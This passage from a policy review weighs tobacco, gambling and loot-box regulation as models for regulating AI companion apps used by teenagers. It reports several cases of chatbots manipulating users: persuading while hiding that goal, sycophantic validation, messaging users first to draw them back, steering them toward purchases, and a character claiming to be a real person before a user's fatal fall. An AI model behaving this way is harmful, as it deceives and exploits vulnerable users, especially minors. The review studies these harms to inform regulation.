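Earlier reviews were much less encouraging. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) found four reviews of moderate quality on advertising bans, none of which showed a clear reduction in smoking. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Tang and colleagues, 2012) found only five usable studies and judged the evidence insufficient. One of the five found slightly more smoking among Australian teenagers where the bans were stronger. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*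 (Palali and van Ours, 2019) found that advertising bans had no effect on whether people in eleven European countries started smoking. Nelson found little or no effect on youth smoking in 66 countries, even from complete bans. The paper discloses that Nelson had been a consultant to a law firm representing the tobacco industry.

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Wilson and colleagues excluded studies of consumption, the kind of evidence that Saffer and Chaloupka had used. If smokers cut down from 20 cigarettes a day to 15, consumption falls by a quarter but the number of smokers stays the same.

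The researchers also used different comparisons. Many older studies tracked a whole country's advertising spending over time. Saffer argues that national spending is usually so high that small changes make no visible difference, so these studies would miss an effect even if advertising recruits smokers. Nelson compared countries with and without bans at roughly the same time. If governments are more likely to ban advertising where many people smoke, this comparison will hide some of a ban's benefit. Saffer found that pattern with drinking and bans on alcohol advertising. Palali and van Ours relied on people's memories of when they started smoking.

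Comprehensive advertising bans probably reduce smoking modestly, mainly by preventing people from starting. *The Association between Point-of-Sale Advertising Bans and Youth Experimental Smoking*, which used surveys from 130 countries, found that young people's odds of having tried smoking were 37% lower where governments banned advertising in shops. But countries with these bans tend to have stricter tobacco policies generally, so the bans may explain only part of the difference.

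### Betting advertisements in British sport

British gambling companies introduced a voluntary "whistle-to-whistle" ban in August 2019. They agreed not to show betting commercials before 9pm during live matches or in the five minutes before and after them. The ban did not apply to horse and dog racing, nor to shirt sponsorship, pitchside boards or social media.

*How did the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,049 televised football matches from the autumns before and after the ban. The average programme had 5.8 gambling commercials before the ban and 2.9 after it. Adjusted for channel, day and time, the reduction was 2.3, nearly all at half-time. Commercials before the match increased by 0.34 per programme, which offset only about an eighth of the reduction in the restricted period. However, *The association between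 the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban and the presence of gambling advertising* (McGrane, Pryce and Field, 2025) found that gambling commercials around horse racing increased by 2.5 per programme.

According to industry figures reported in PoliticsHome's *Children unable to see TV betting ads before 9pm watershed* (2020), children saw 97% fewer betting advertisements in commercial breaks during the hours of the ban. However, *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (Rossi, Moradipour and colleagues, 2025) counted 27,440 gambling messages on television, radio and social media over one opening weekend, 13,262 of them during the hours of the ban.

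Both figures can be right, because the ban removed commercials but left the logos around the pitch. Rossi and colleagues also counted every logo visible in a camera shot, so one shot of ten identical boards added ten messages, though a viewer would hardly notice each one separately. But in the match with the most messages, at least one was visible for a third of the broadcast. Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts starting in the 2026–27 season, but shirt fronts had accounted for less than 10% of the messages.

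These counts measure only exposure. The 2022 men's football World Cup offered a rare chance to study betting itself. ITV, which carries commercials, and the BBC, which doesn't, split the matches, and viewers could not choose which channel showed a given match. For *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 men daily during the group stage. The men bet 16% to 24% more often during ITV's matches than during the BBC's, and their odds of betting at all were 22% to 33% higher.

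The whistle-to-whistle ban was already in force, so this effect came from the advertisements it still allowed before and after play. The study is good evidence that television advertising prompts betting. But its participants were men aged 18 to 45 who already bet on football, so it doesn't show whether advertising draws children into gambling.

Britain also restricts the content of gambling advertisements. Until October 2022, the advertising code barred those that appealed more to under-18s than to adults. It now bars any that are likely to appeal strongly to under-18s, regardless of their appeal to adults. This keeps most star footballers and many influencers out of gambling advertisements. The regulator has treated 100,000 or more followers under 18 as a sign of strong appeal, even if they are a small share of a celebrity's audience.

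But the rule still allows a betting logo on a star's shirt, because the code doesn't cover sponsorship. Rossi and colleagues found that 371 of the 486 social media advertisements in their sample fell outside the regulator's remit. Many gambling companies also post jokes and football chat, and 70% of 280 such posts were not clearly identifiable as advertising. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether children gambled less after the rule changed.

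### Wider gambling bans in Spain, Italy and the Netherlands

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Spain. A 2020 decree restricted the hours for broadcast gambling advertisements, banned sponsorship of professional teams and limited bonuses. *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance*, a systematic review, describes a study that used official data to compare outcomes after the decree with the earlier trend. Gamblers opened 263,000 fewer online accounts than expected, and the total amount bet fell by €216 million. Companies also spent €20 million less on advertising and €5.3 million less on sponsorship, so they did not move all the money elsewhere. But the behaviour of existing gamblers did not change significantly.

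The Spanish study had no comparison country, and the pandemic had disrupted the trend. Only adults can hold legal accounts, so the study provides little evidence about children who bet through someone else. Spain's Supreme Court has since annulled parts of the decree but left the main restrictions on football in place, according to *Between fiscal returns and social harm*.

Italy went further on paper. In 2018 it adopted a general ban on gambling advertising and sponsorship, which was still in force in August 2026 (SBC News, 2026). Gambling companies responded by creating "alibi brands" such as LeoVegas.news, which looked like the betting brand but claimed to offer something else. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole*, a review of marketing restrictions, found that cryptocurrency and trading apps also moved into football sponsorship. It describes the evidence on near-total bans as mostly commentary and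 policy analysis, with data on gambling behaviour only beginning to appear. Italy's experience is therefore better evidence of how companies get around a ban than of whether a ban reduces gambling.

The Netherlands banned untargeted gambling advertising, including television and billboards, from July 2023, and extended the ban to sports sponsorship two years later. Companies can still advertise online if they can show that at least 95% of the people they reach are 24 or older (Government of the Netherlands' *Minister Weerwind bans untargeted advertising for online games of chance* (2023)). A campaign that reached a million people could therefore include 50,000 people under 24 and still comply. The Dutch gambling regulator, Ksa, has reported a decline in online advertising, but this is again evidence about exposure. The official 2024 evaluation of the country's online gambling law didn't cover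 the ban's effects, as an industry association complained in Vixio's *Inadequate Dutch Online Gambling Law Implementation Requires Urgent Changes*.

Saad and colleagues' pooled results and the Spanish data both suggest that advertising bans reduce the number of people who start smoking or gambling, but show little sign of an effect on those who already do. A ban on advertising companion apps would likewise most benefit teenagers who have never used one.

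### How companion apps reach teenagers

Advertising probably matters more for companion apps than it did for cigarettes by the time governments restricted them, because almost everyone already knew what a cigarette was. Many teenagers have never tried a companion app, so an advertisement can bring in a new user instead of taking one from a rival.

The most visible advertisements appear on social media. In 2024 the magazine *Wired* searched Meta's public advertising library and found thousands of advertisements for sexualised "AI girlfriend" apps. The search showed which advertisements ran on Facebook and Instagram, but not how many teenagers saw them. No one appears to have published a systematic count of the companion advertisements that reach minors. Researchers could produce one by setting up test accounts with a registered age of 15, scrolling for a fixed time each day and recording every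 advertisement, much as Rossi and colleagues did with football.

A ban on targeting minors might not be enough, because social media platforms can show an advertisement to the people most likely to install the app, based on who has installed it so far. If lonely 16-year-olds install companion apps more often than others, the platform may direct the advertisement to them even if the company never asked to reach teenagers. A rule based on who sees the advertisement would deal with this better. It would also need an absolute limit, like the British test for celebrities, because a percentage limit like the Dutch one allows a large campaign to reach many children.

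Influencers are harder to regulate. ASCoR (2026), a communication research centre at the University of Amsterdam, describes how celebrities popular with young people spread online gambling advertisements in the Netherlands before the government banned the use of role models. A similar rule could stop companion companies from paying creators with many young followers, but it would not cover teenagers who post their favourite Character.AI conversations on TikTok. Those posts cost the company nothing and may persuade the teenagers' friends more effectively than paid promotion.

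App store pages also work as advertisements, and an age rating on the page can reassure parents. In a lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's app was rated 12 and over until 2024. Regulators can oversee these pages fairly easily, because they are public and there are only two major stores. Britain's advertising regulator already applies its rules to store pages that fail to mention a game's loot boxes.

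Companies that own a popular social network can promote a chatbot without buying advertisements. Snapchat put its chatbot, My AI, at the top of users' chat lists in 2023, and Meta offers AI characters inside Instagram. A ban on advertisements for companion chatbots would still allow this kind of promotion, while small companies would lose their main way of finding users. An effective ban would have to cover prominent placement within apps too.

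American law makes such a broad ban difficult. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco near schools and playgrounds, partly because it would have kept too much information from adults. States may therefore be able to pass only narrow advertising bans, which have the weakest record.

### When the product promotes itself

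Once a teenager has installed a companion app, the company can promote it without outside advertising. Unlike a cigarette, a companion can message users to draw them back. The app Linky even sends messages from characters the user has never contacted. In July 2025 Meta confirmed that it was testing characters that message users first. A character could follow up within 14 days with someone who had sent it at least five messages, and would stop if the person didn't answer.

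The nearest equivalent in gambling to a companion app's messages is direct marketing by text and email. McGrane and colleagues cite research that followed gamblers over time and linked such marketing to stronger intentions to bet and higher spending. But a betting company's text usually contains an offer, which makes it recognisable as advertising. A companion app might send "I was thinking about what you said about your sister", which contains no offer, names no product and may be different for every user. Advertising regulators typically judge one advertisement at a time, after a complaint, and would struggle to decide which of these messages were promotional.

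Regulators can limit when a companion sends messages much more easily than what it says. An inspector with a phone and a test account can check compliance with California's rule that notifications to minors must be off by default. The rule will not affect what the companion writes while the app is open, including the hints that keep users from leaving.

Advertising rules are better suited to sales pitches by a character. Journalists reported in 2023 that Replika companions had sent free users blurred intimate pictures and that users had to subscribe to see them. European and British consumer law already bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. A character that said "Ask your mum for the premium plan" would clearly break that rule, but one that said "I wish I could show you my new dress" might not. California's law covers requests for purchases to keep the relationship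 going, so characters can still offer outfits, voices or pictures that the relationship doesn't depend on.

American children's television suggests a simpler rule. Since the 1970s, American regulators have restricted "host selling", in which a programme's characters promote products during or next to the programme, because young children trust the characters and may not realise that they are watching an advertisement. A similar rule for companion apps would require companies to present every paid offer in a separate, plainly labelled part of the app. The character could not mention, hint at or react to a purchase. This would be stricter than California's law but easier to apply, since an inspector would not have to decide whether a request was manipulative. However, a chatbot trained on records of who subscribed could still learn to steer conversations towards locked features without any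 scripted pitch.

Advertisements for other companies' products can appear beside a conversation or within it. HiWaifu's full-screen video advertisements are separate from the chat and easy to recognise. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it would label them, place them below the answers and not show them to users under 18. A paid recommendation inside a companion's reply is far more troubling, because a teenager who trusts the companion as a friend and has just told it about her acne may take its suggestion of a face cream as advice, even with a small label underneath.

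An advertising rule can cover both kinds of promotion, because another company pays for them. Those payments are recorded in contracts and invoices, so a regulator can find out which products a company agreed to promote without having to read millions of conversations. A full ban on third-party advertising to minors would be easier to check than California's rules on labels and targeting, because any such ad shown to an inspector using a teenager's account would be a violation.

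A ban on third-party advertisements would remove one reason for companies to keep teenagers talking, because longer conversations would no longer create more advertising space to sell. But the companies would still need income from their young users, or a reason to keep serving them at a loss. They might push subscriptions and in-app purchases harder, much as tobacco companies moved their promotion from billboards to shops. A law that bans third-party advertisements should therefore also restrict sales pitches by the apps' characters.

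## Warnings, disclosed odds and public campaigns

Governments often use warnings and public campaigns when they are unwilling to ban a product, because these leave adults free to buy it. Some warnings give facts, such as the odds of winning a prize or the risk of cancer. Others interrupt people with reminders while they use the product. Public campaigns aim to change the image of a product or its sellers before teenagers decide whether to try it.

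*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper on disclaimers in AI advice, points out that people have to notice a warning, understand it and see that it matters to their decision. They then have to act on it. If 80% of users notice a warning, half of those learn something from it, and one in ten of those changes what they do, the warning changes the behaviour of only 4% of users.

### Loot box odds

Published odds can reduce spending only if players see them before paying, work out the likely total cost, and then decide not to buy. Working out that cost is harder than it sounds. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) mentions a £2.50 loot box with a 0.0008% chance of a particular rare reward. A player who kept buying until the reward appeared would spend £312,500 on average.

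Researchers have checked whether the highest-earning iPhone games in four countries disclose their odds at all. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) studies South Korea and compares it with the other three.

| Country | Year of data | Main basis for disclosure | Share of games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2020 | Specific law | 95.6% |
| South Korea | 2024 | Specific law | 84.4% |
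| United Kingdom | 2021 | Industry rules | 64.0% |
| Netherlands | 2024 | Industry rules and general consumer law | About a third |

Games disclosed loot box odds more often where a specific law required it. South Korea's figure may understate compliance, because Xiao and Park began checking on the day the law took effect and counted only odds that players could find from the purchase page. The Chinese count also included odds published on a game's website.

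Few companies made the odds easy to see. In China, Xiao and colleagues found that only 5.5% of games with loot boxes displayed the odds automatically on the purchase page. In Britain, one game in 75 did. Another game there explained how to find its odds in the 85th of 117 answers on a help page. Players also have to trust that the published odds are accurate. In January 2024, South Korea's consumer regulator fined the game company Nexon about $8.9 million for deliberately publishing false ones.

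When sellers can choose, they tend to hide the odds. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which some of the 802 participants sold lotteries to others. More than 80% of sellers concealed the probabilities, highlighted rare wins, or did both, and buyers became willing to pay up to six times a lottery's average payout. Correcting buyers' beliefs may not be enough to reduce spending. In another experiment, extra information made gamers less optimistic about winning the top prize without significantly reducing what they would pay.

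Evidence from real players is weaker because it is self-reported. In the Chinese survey in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen the odds, and 72.4% of those said this had not changed their spending. About 20% said they spent less and 10% said they spent more. Without spending records, nobody can tell whether total spending fell. It may have risen if the people who spent more were the heaviest buyers.

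Clearer wording could help people understand disclosed odds. Gambling machines in Britain usually state the share of stakes that they return to players, such as 90%. When researchers reworded this as the share that the machine keeps, 66.5% of gamblers understood it, compared with 45.6% for the usual wording. *Probability disclosures are not enough* (Xiao and Newall, 2022) argues that games should also simplify the rewards themselves. One Chinese game had 433 types of loot box, too many for any table of percentages to make easy to follow.

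A label saying that a game contains loot boxes requires less effort from parents, but they need to see it when they choose the game. In *Beneath the label* (2023), Xiao found that 71.0% of popular games with loot boxes on Google Play lacked the label, largely because the rating system required it only for games submitted after February 2022. Apple's store had no way to display one. A year later, 31 of the 90 South Korean games with loot boxes also lacked the Google Play label. Only about 7% of social media advertisements for such games in a British sample disclosed the loot boxes, although the advertising regulator requires it.

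### Pictures and plain packs

A cigarette warning is hard to miss, since a pack-a-day smoker may see it 20 times a day. Most smokers already know that smoking causes cancer, so a picture of a diseased lung adds little information. The picture is meant to make a familiar risk feel immediate enough that a smoker tries to quit or a teenager refuses a first cigarette.

The best trial of picture warnings randomly assigned 2,149 American adult smokers to four weeks of packs with either pictures on the front and back or the usual text warning on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. In a smaller, three-month trial, pictures made cigarettes less appealing but did not reduce how much people smoked.

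Canada introduced pictorial warnings at the end of 2000. Researchers who used the United States as a comparison estimated that the warnings reduced the smoking rate by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points. This effect is surprisingly large given the trial results, though national warnings also reach people who have never bought a pack. Canada was also changing other tobacco policies at the time, and an earlier study without the American comparison found no clear effect on the number of smokers.

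Plain packaging removes the brand's colours and logo from the pack, which had become one of the last places where tobacco companies could advertise. Australia introduced it in December 2012 and enlarged the pictorial warnings from 30% to 75% of the front of the pack at the same time. The smoking rate averaged 19.4% in the 34 months before the change and 17.2% in the 34 months after. The government's review attributed 0.55 of those 2.2 percentage points to the new packs, but nobody can separate the effect of removing the logos from that of enlarging the pictures. A study funded by Philip Morris found no effect on 14- to 17-year-olds, but its monthly samples of teenagers were so small that it could have missed a modest effect.

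### Messages while people gamble

A reminder during play has to break the gambler's concentration and persuade them to stop while the game is still running. British bookmakers adopted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in 2014 and used it in shop windows, on websites and in advertisements until 2021. In early versions, the word "fun" was larger than the rest.

In the first experiment, 506 football fans saw betting advertisements with or without the slogan and could then place small bets. Glenday (2019) reported that those who saw the slogan bet slightly more. The researchers followed up with an online roulette game for 1,500 people and a football betting site for 1,000. Participants received a £3 bonus that they could keep or gamble with. Newall (2020) reported that no version of the slogan reduced gambling, and that the strongest tendency in each of the three experiments was towards more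 gambling. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) later published results in *The Lancet Public Health*. The bookmakers' replacement slogan, "Take time to think", did no better in a similar experiment.

These experiments measured betting within minutes of people seeing the slogan, so they can't rule out a slow effect on attitudes. But the slogan gave gamblers no information about how much they had lost or how long they had played, and they had to judge for themselves when the fun had stopped.

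Pop-up messages on gambling machines look more promising. A 2021 meta-analysis of 18 studies found that pop-ups changed behaviour by about half a standard deviation and beliefs by slightly less. That effect on behaviour means the average person who saw a pop-up gambled more cautiously than about 69% of those who did not. However, results varied widely, and many of the studies took place in laboratories, where people were playing with little of their own money.

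Results from a real gambling website were more sobering. The site showed a pop-up to players who had made 1,000 consecutive plays on an online slot game. With a plain message, players stopped at that point in 0.67% of sessions. With a fuller message that compared them with other players and corrected common mistakes about luck, they stopped in 1.39%. The fuller message roughly doubled the rate, but players still carried on in nearly 99% of sessions. People who had already played that long were perhaps the least likely to listen.

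### "truth" and "Think. Don't Smoke"

A campaign can reach teenagers before the moment of choice, but it has to get their attention, persuade them to see the product differently, and leave an impression that lasts until someone offers them a cigarette. The United States had two national campaigns with that aim at about the same time, and they differed in who controlled them.

Philip Morris launched "Think. Don't Smoke" in 1998. Its advertisements showed teenagers turning down cigarettes, with the message that you don't need to smoke to be cool. They included little about disease or addiction, and nothing about how tobacco companies had recruited young smokers. In 2000, a foundation created by the companies' 1998 settlement with the states launched the "truth" campaign, which presented smoking as something that dishonest companies were doing to teenagers. In one advertisement, young people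 piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from tobacco.

National telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, before the "truth" campaign started and ten months into it, linked seeing its advertisements with stronger attitudes against tobacco. The surveys mostly found no such link for the Philip Morris advertisements, and teenagers who had seen those were more open to smoking. This may be because teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes remembered a tobacco company's advertisements better. A later study avoided that problem by measuring exposure with television audience figures instead of memory. It found that tobacco companies' advertisements aimed at young people had no clear effect on smoking, but that those telling parents to talk to their children were associated with more smoking among older teenagers.

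Advertisements for "truth" reached some local television markets much more than others, and evaluators used this difference to estimate how far the campaign reduced smoking. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the evaluators attributed about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The foundation behind "truth" helped produce this estimate, and markets with more exposure may have differed in other ways. Still, smoking fell more where exposure was heavier, as one would expect if the campaign worked.

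Tobacco companies ultimately paid for both campaigns, because settlement money funded "truth". The lesson for prevention is therefore about who controls the message. A company that sells the product has good reason to avoid the arguments most likely to put teenagers off it, and it can point to its campaign when legislators propose something stricter. Independent campaigns can also fail. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on an anti-drug campaign from 1998 to 2004, and its evaluators found no reduction in marijuana use among young people. They suspected that so many advertisements had made marijuana use seem more common.

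### "You are talking to an AI"

The most common chatbot warning is that the user is talking to an AI, which users usually know. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell users this unless it is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a test of such a notice, run a week before the rule took effect, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to persuade them and hide that goal.

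| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly 98% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it, although 29.5% of those who saw no label also thought they had seen one. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions contained new information, and people who received them became more aware of being persuaded and argued back more.

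*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to companion use. In it, 2,610 adults discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything measured. Other participants read a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and for some the warning added that this could harm relationships and well-being. These warnings slightly reduced trust and people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again. They did not reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to make amends, and people felt just as understood and cared for.

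The study can't rule out a small benefit. The plain sycophancy warning lowered participants' feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. Even a reduction of 0.19 would leave most of the flattery's influence intact.

A fuller disclosure worked for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr but not for Ibrahim and colleagues, and two differences between the disclosures may explain why. The first quoted a definite plan, while the second warned of something that "may" happen. The subject also differed, and people may find it easier to discount a stranger's case for a policy than to discount being told that they behaved well. A companion tells users that they behaved well far more often than it argues for a policy.

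A law could require a more informative notice than "this is an AI". For example, a company might have to tell users that it trained the character on records of which replies kept people talking. Inspectors could check that statement against the company's training records. Nobody has tested whether such a notice would change how teenagers use a companion, and its effect might fade once they have seen it many times.

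### The case that reminders do harm

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may not help and could even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. The researchers start from evidence that people form strong attachments to companions even when they know these are AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in users' online discussions.

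Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school. Confiding deepens attachment, so reminding users that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the bond that legislators want to weaken. It could also hurt isolated users to hear that their only source of support isn't real, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases a user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot.

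This mechanism is plausible, but there is no direct test of it. The banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't make people feel less understood or cared for, which is weak evidence against both a large benefit and a large harm. But the participants were recruited for the study and had only an eight-message chat with a chatbot they didn't know. A teenager who has talked to one character every night for a year could react quite differently.

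The best argument for reminders is that some users are confused, sometimes by the chatbots themselves. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often claimed to have needs of their own, such as constant reassurance that the user loved them. One said her companion seemed more like a person than a tool once it began sending messages first. In 2025 Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old American had died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot character that had repeatedly told him it was real. The chat had carried an AI notice, but a notice in small print can't do much when the character contradicts it, so stopping the character from claiming to be human probably matters more. Younger children may also need reminders, since many believe voice assistants have feelings.

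A second argument comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which randomly assigned adults to use a companion or play word games for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on their social lives, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. A reminder might reduce that influence if it made the companion seem less human. However, the experiment didn't include reminders, and people may come to see a companion as more human because it has affected them, rather than the other way round.

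Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want research on when to send them and when to pause them, for example while a user is in distress. New York and, for known minors, California require reminders every three hours, whatever the conversation is about. A legislature could let companies delay a reminder during a crisis and connect the user to a person instead, but companies would then have to detect crises correctly.

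### Reminders to take a break

A break reminder tells the user how long she has been talking, which she may not have noticed. There appears to be no published randomised trial of break reminders in a companion app, so the nearest evidence comes from other apps. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared ordinary screen-time reminders on short-video apps with interventions that gradually made scrolling harder. People responded faster to the ordinary reminders and rated them better, perhaps because they already knew them from the apps. The study lasted only seven days, and its authors expect people to start ignoring any fixed reminder as it becomes familiar.

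*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that showed people warnings about risks in their own chatbot conversations. Participants spent one week without the warnings and the next with them, so any change could also have come from doing different tasks or knowing what the researchers were studying. The paper recommends repeating warnings less and letting users control how often they appear. However, a teenager who wants to keep talking could use that setting to turn the warnings off.

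The slot-machine results suggest that break reminders would work better if they were more specific, such as "You have been talking for three hours, twice as long as yesterday" instead of "Remember to take a break". A user can check the specific version against her own memory of the evening. But a companion chatbot, unlike a slot machine, can respond to the reminder. If the app suggests a break and the character then says there is one more thing it wanted to tell her, she will probably keep talking. An evaluation should record what the chatbot writes in the minutes after each reminder, as well as whether the user leaves.

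### A campaign about companion apps

A campaign modelled on "truth" would tell teenagers how companies make a companion hard to leave, not that talking to a chatbot is sad or childish. It would have plenty of material, because companies have published experiments on lengthening conversations. It would also reach teenagers before they have a companion to defend, and give them the kind of information that halved persuasion in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

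Anti-smoking campaigns are only a partial guide to campaigns about companion apps. A campaign that made companion users look pathetic might lead the loneliest ones to hide their use, and some might give up a chatbot that had been pointing them towards help. Advertisements could also introduce the apps to children who had never heard of them, as the anti-drug campaign may have done with marijuana. A cautious government would first test the advertisements on small groups of teenagers, including some who already use companions.

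The organisers of a public campaign could buy more advertising in some randomly chosen regions than in others and compare how use of companion apps changes. AI companies could fund the campaign through a compulsory levy, with an independent body deciding the content of the advertisements. British gambling companies have paid such a levy for research, prevention and treatment since April 2025.

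## Limits on time, spending and price

Governments can restrict how much people use a legal product by taxing it, capping what they can stake or lose, or limiting the hours of use. Of these measures, tobacco taxes have the best evidence. South Korean and Chinese restrictions on video games are the closest precedents for California's limits on chatbot sessions, but they have a much weaker record.

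### Tobacco taxes

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise reduces purchases by about 5%. Young people usually respond more than older adults because they have less money and smoke less. *Projecting the impact of strengthened tobacco control policy on disparities*, a model of American states with persistently high smoking rates, used these elasticities from earlier research:

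| | Income up to 138% of the poverty line | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | −0.516 | −0.201 |
| Adults aged 25 and over | −0.295 | −0.115 |

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $8 and a new tax adds $1.50, or 18.75%. Among poorer young people, the number who take up smoking would be expected to fall by 18.75% × 0.516, or about 9.7%. If 200 out of 1,000 would have started at the old price, about 181 would start at the new one. Among better-off young people, the expected fall is 3.8%, from 200 to about 192.

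A price rise also leads people who still smoke to smoke less. Tobacconomics' *World No Tobacco Day 2020* (2020) gives a price elasticity of −0.767 for cigarette purchases by Argentinians aged 15 to 25, so a 20% price rise should cut the number of cigarettes they buy by about 15%. The share who smoke would fall by only 6%, and the remaining smokers would cut down by about 10%.

Recent European evidence is less certain. *Impact of cigarette prices and age-of-sale policies on smoking prevalence among youth* (Teshima, Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 EU countries between 2012 and 2023. Each extra euro on a pack was associated with 1.7 percentage points less smoking at ages 15 to 24, but the confidence interval ran from a 3.9-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. At average European prices and smoking rates, the central estimate implies an elasticity of roughly −0.3, the same as in Argentina.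 The association was clear among young men, at 3.4 points, and absent among young women. Teshima and colleagues suggest that girls more often get cigarettes from friends and relatives, so they don't pay the higher price themselves.

Companies can weaken a tobacco tax by absorbing part of it or offering discounts, and smokers can switch to cheaper rolling tobacco. Even so, *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter et al., 2023) covered 476 studies and found that tax increases were among the most effective tobacco policies.

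A tax on companion subscriptions would probably work less well. Most companion apps are free to start, and a percentage tax raises no money from free use. Teenagers who dropped a taxed subscription could switch to the free version, which may carry more advertising. A government could instead charge companies for each hour that minors spend on their chatbots. Users would not notice the charge, but companies would have less reason to prolong conversations. Nobody has tried this, and companies might respond by excluding minors.

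### Britain's caps on slot stakes

Until 2025, British law limited stakes on slot machines in arcades and betting shops but not on the same kind of game online. An online cap of £5 per spin took effect in April 2025, followed in May by a £2 cap for people aged 18 to 24. The UK government's *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain* justified the lower cap on the grounds that young adults suffer more gambling harm and may be more willing to take risks.

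A stake cap slows losses. Someone who makes 600 spins an hour at £5 each stakes £3,000. If the game returns 95% of stakes on average, they can expect to lose £150 an hour, compared with £60 at £2 a spin.

The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compared figures from Britain's largest online operators for the first three months of 2026 with those for the same months of 2025, just before the caps took effect.

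| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players' total losses | about £690 million | £773 million |
| Spins | about 23.5 billion | 25.1 billion |
| Loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Individual sessions became shorter and slightly cheaper, while total losses rose by 12%. Some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, so sessions may not have shortened as much as reported. The rise in total losses doesn't show that the caps failed, because losses might have risen faster without them. The £5 cap also affected little of the market. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, about 20% of customers had staked more than £5 at least once in a year, but such stakes made up only 0.6% of spins.

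The published figures don't cover young adults separately, so they can't show whether the £2 cap worked. Researchers with access to operators' records could compare 24-year-olds with 25-year-olds, who are very similar but have different caps. An official evaluation is under way and includes diary studies with young gamblers. In *Evaluation update*, Sutcliffe (2026) said the Commission planned to publish a report by the end of 2026.

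Some gamblers may respond to restrictions by leaving the legal market. In one experiment, 8.5% of online gamblers consistently moved their spending to unlicensed sites, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study*.

### Loss and deposit limits

Stake caps don't limit how much a person can lose in a month. Many gambling sites let customers set a limit on their deposits or losses, but few customers do. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% set one. In Australia, messages encouraging customers to set a deposit limit raised the share who did so to 0.71%, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message. People who set limits went on to gamble less, but they may already have decided to cut down.

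Norway makes limits compulsory at Norsk Tipping, its state gambling company. In 2023 the company capped losses for customers under 20 at 2,000 kroner (roughly $200) a month. About 2,000 of its 30,000 active customers under 20 had lost more than that in at least one month of the previous year (SBC News, 2023), so the cap would have affected about 7% of them. The company later introduced monthly caps of 3,000 kroner for ages 20 and 21 and 5,000 kroner for ages 22 to 24 (Norsk Tipping, 2025).

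A higher cap may affect almost nobody. The betting company bwin limited how much its customers could deposit. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 0.3% of 47,000 customers went over the limit in two years. Those customers' betting became slightly worse afterwards.

Gambling problems in Norway have halved since 2019, according to *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. Loss limits may have contributed, but Norway also blocked payments to foreign sites and cut gambling advertising, so nobody can say how much. Norway's gambling regulator is still worried about young people. SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026) reported that Norsk Tipping's online casino players had doubled to 400,000 in five years,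 and that the regulator feared more gambling problems despite the limits.

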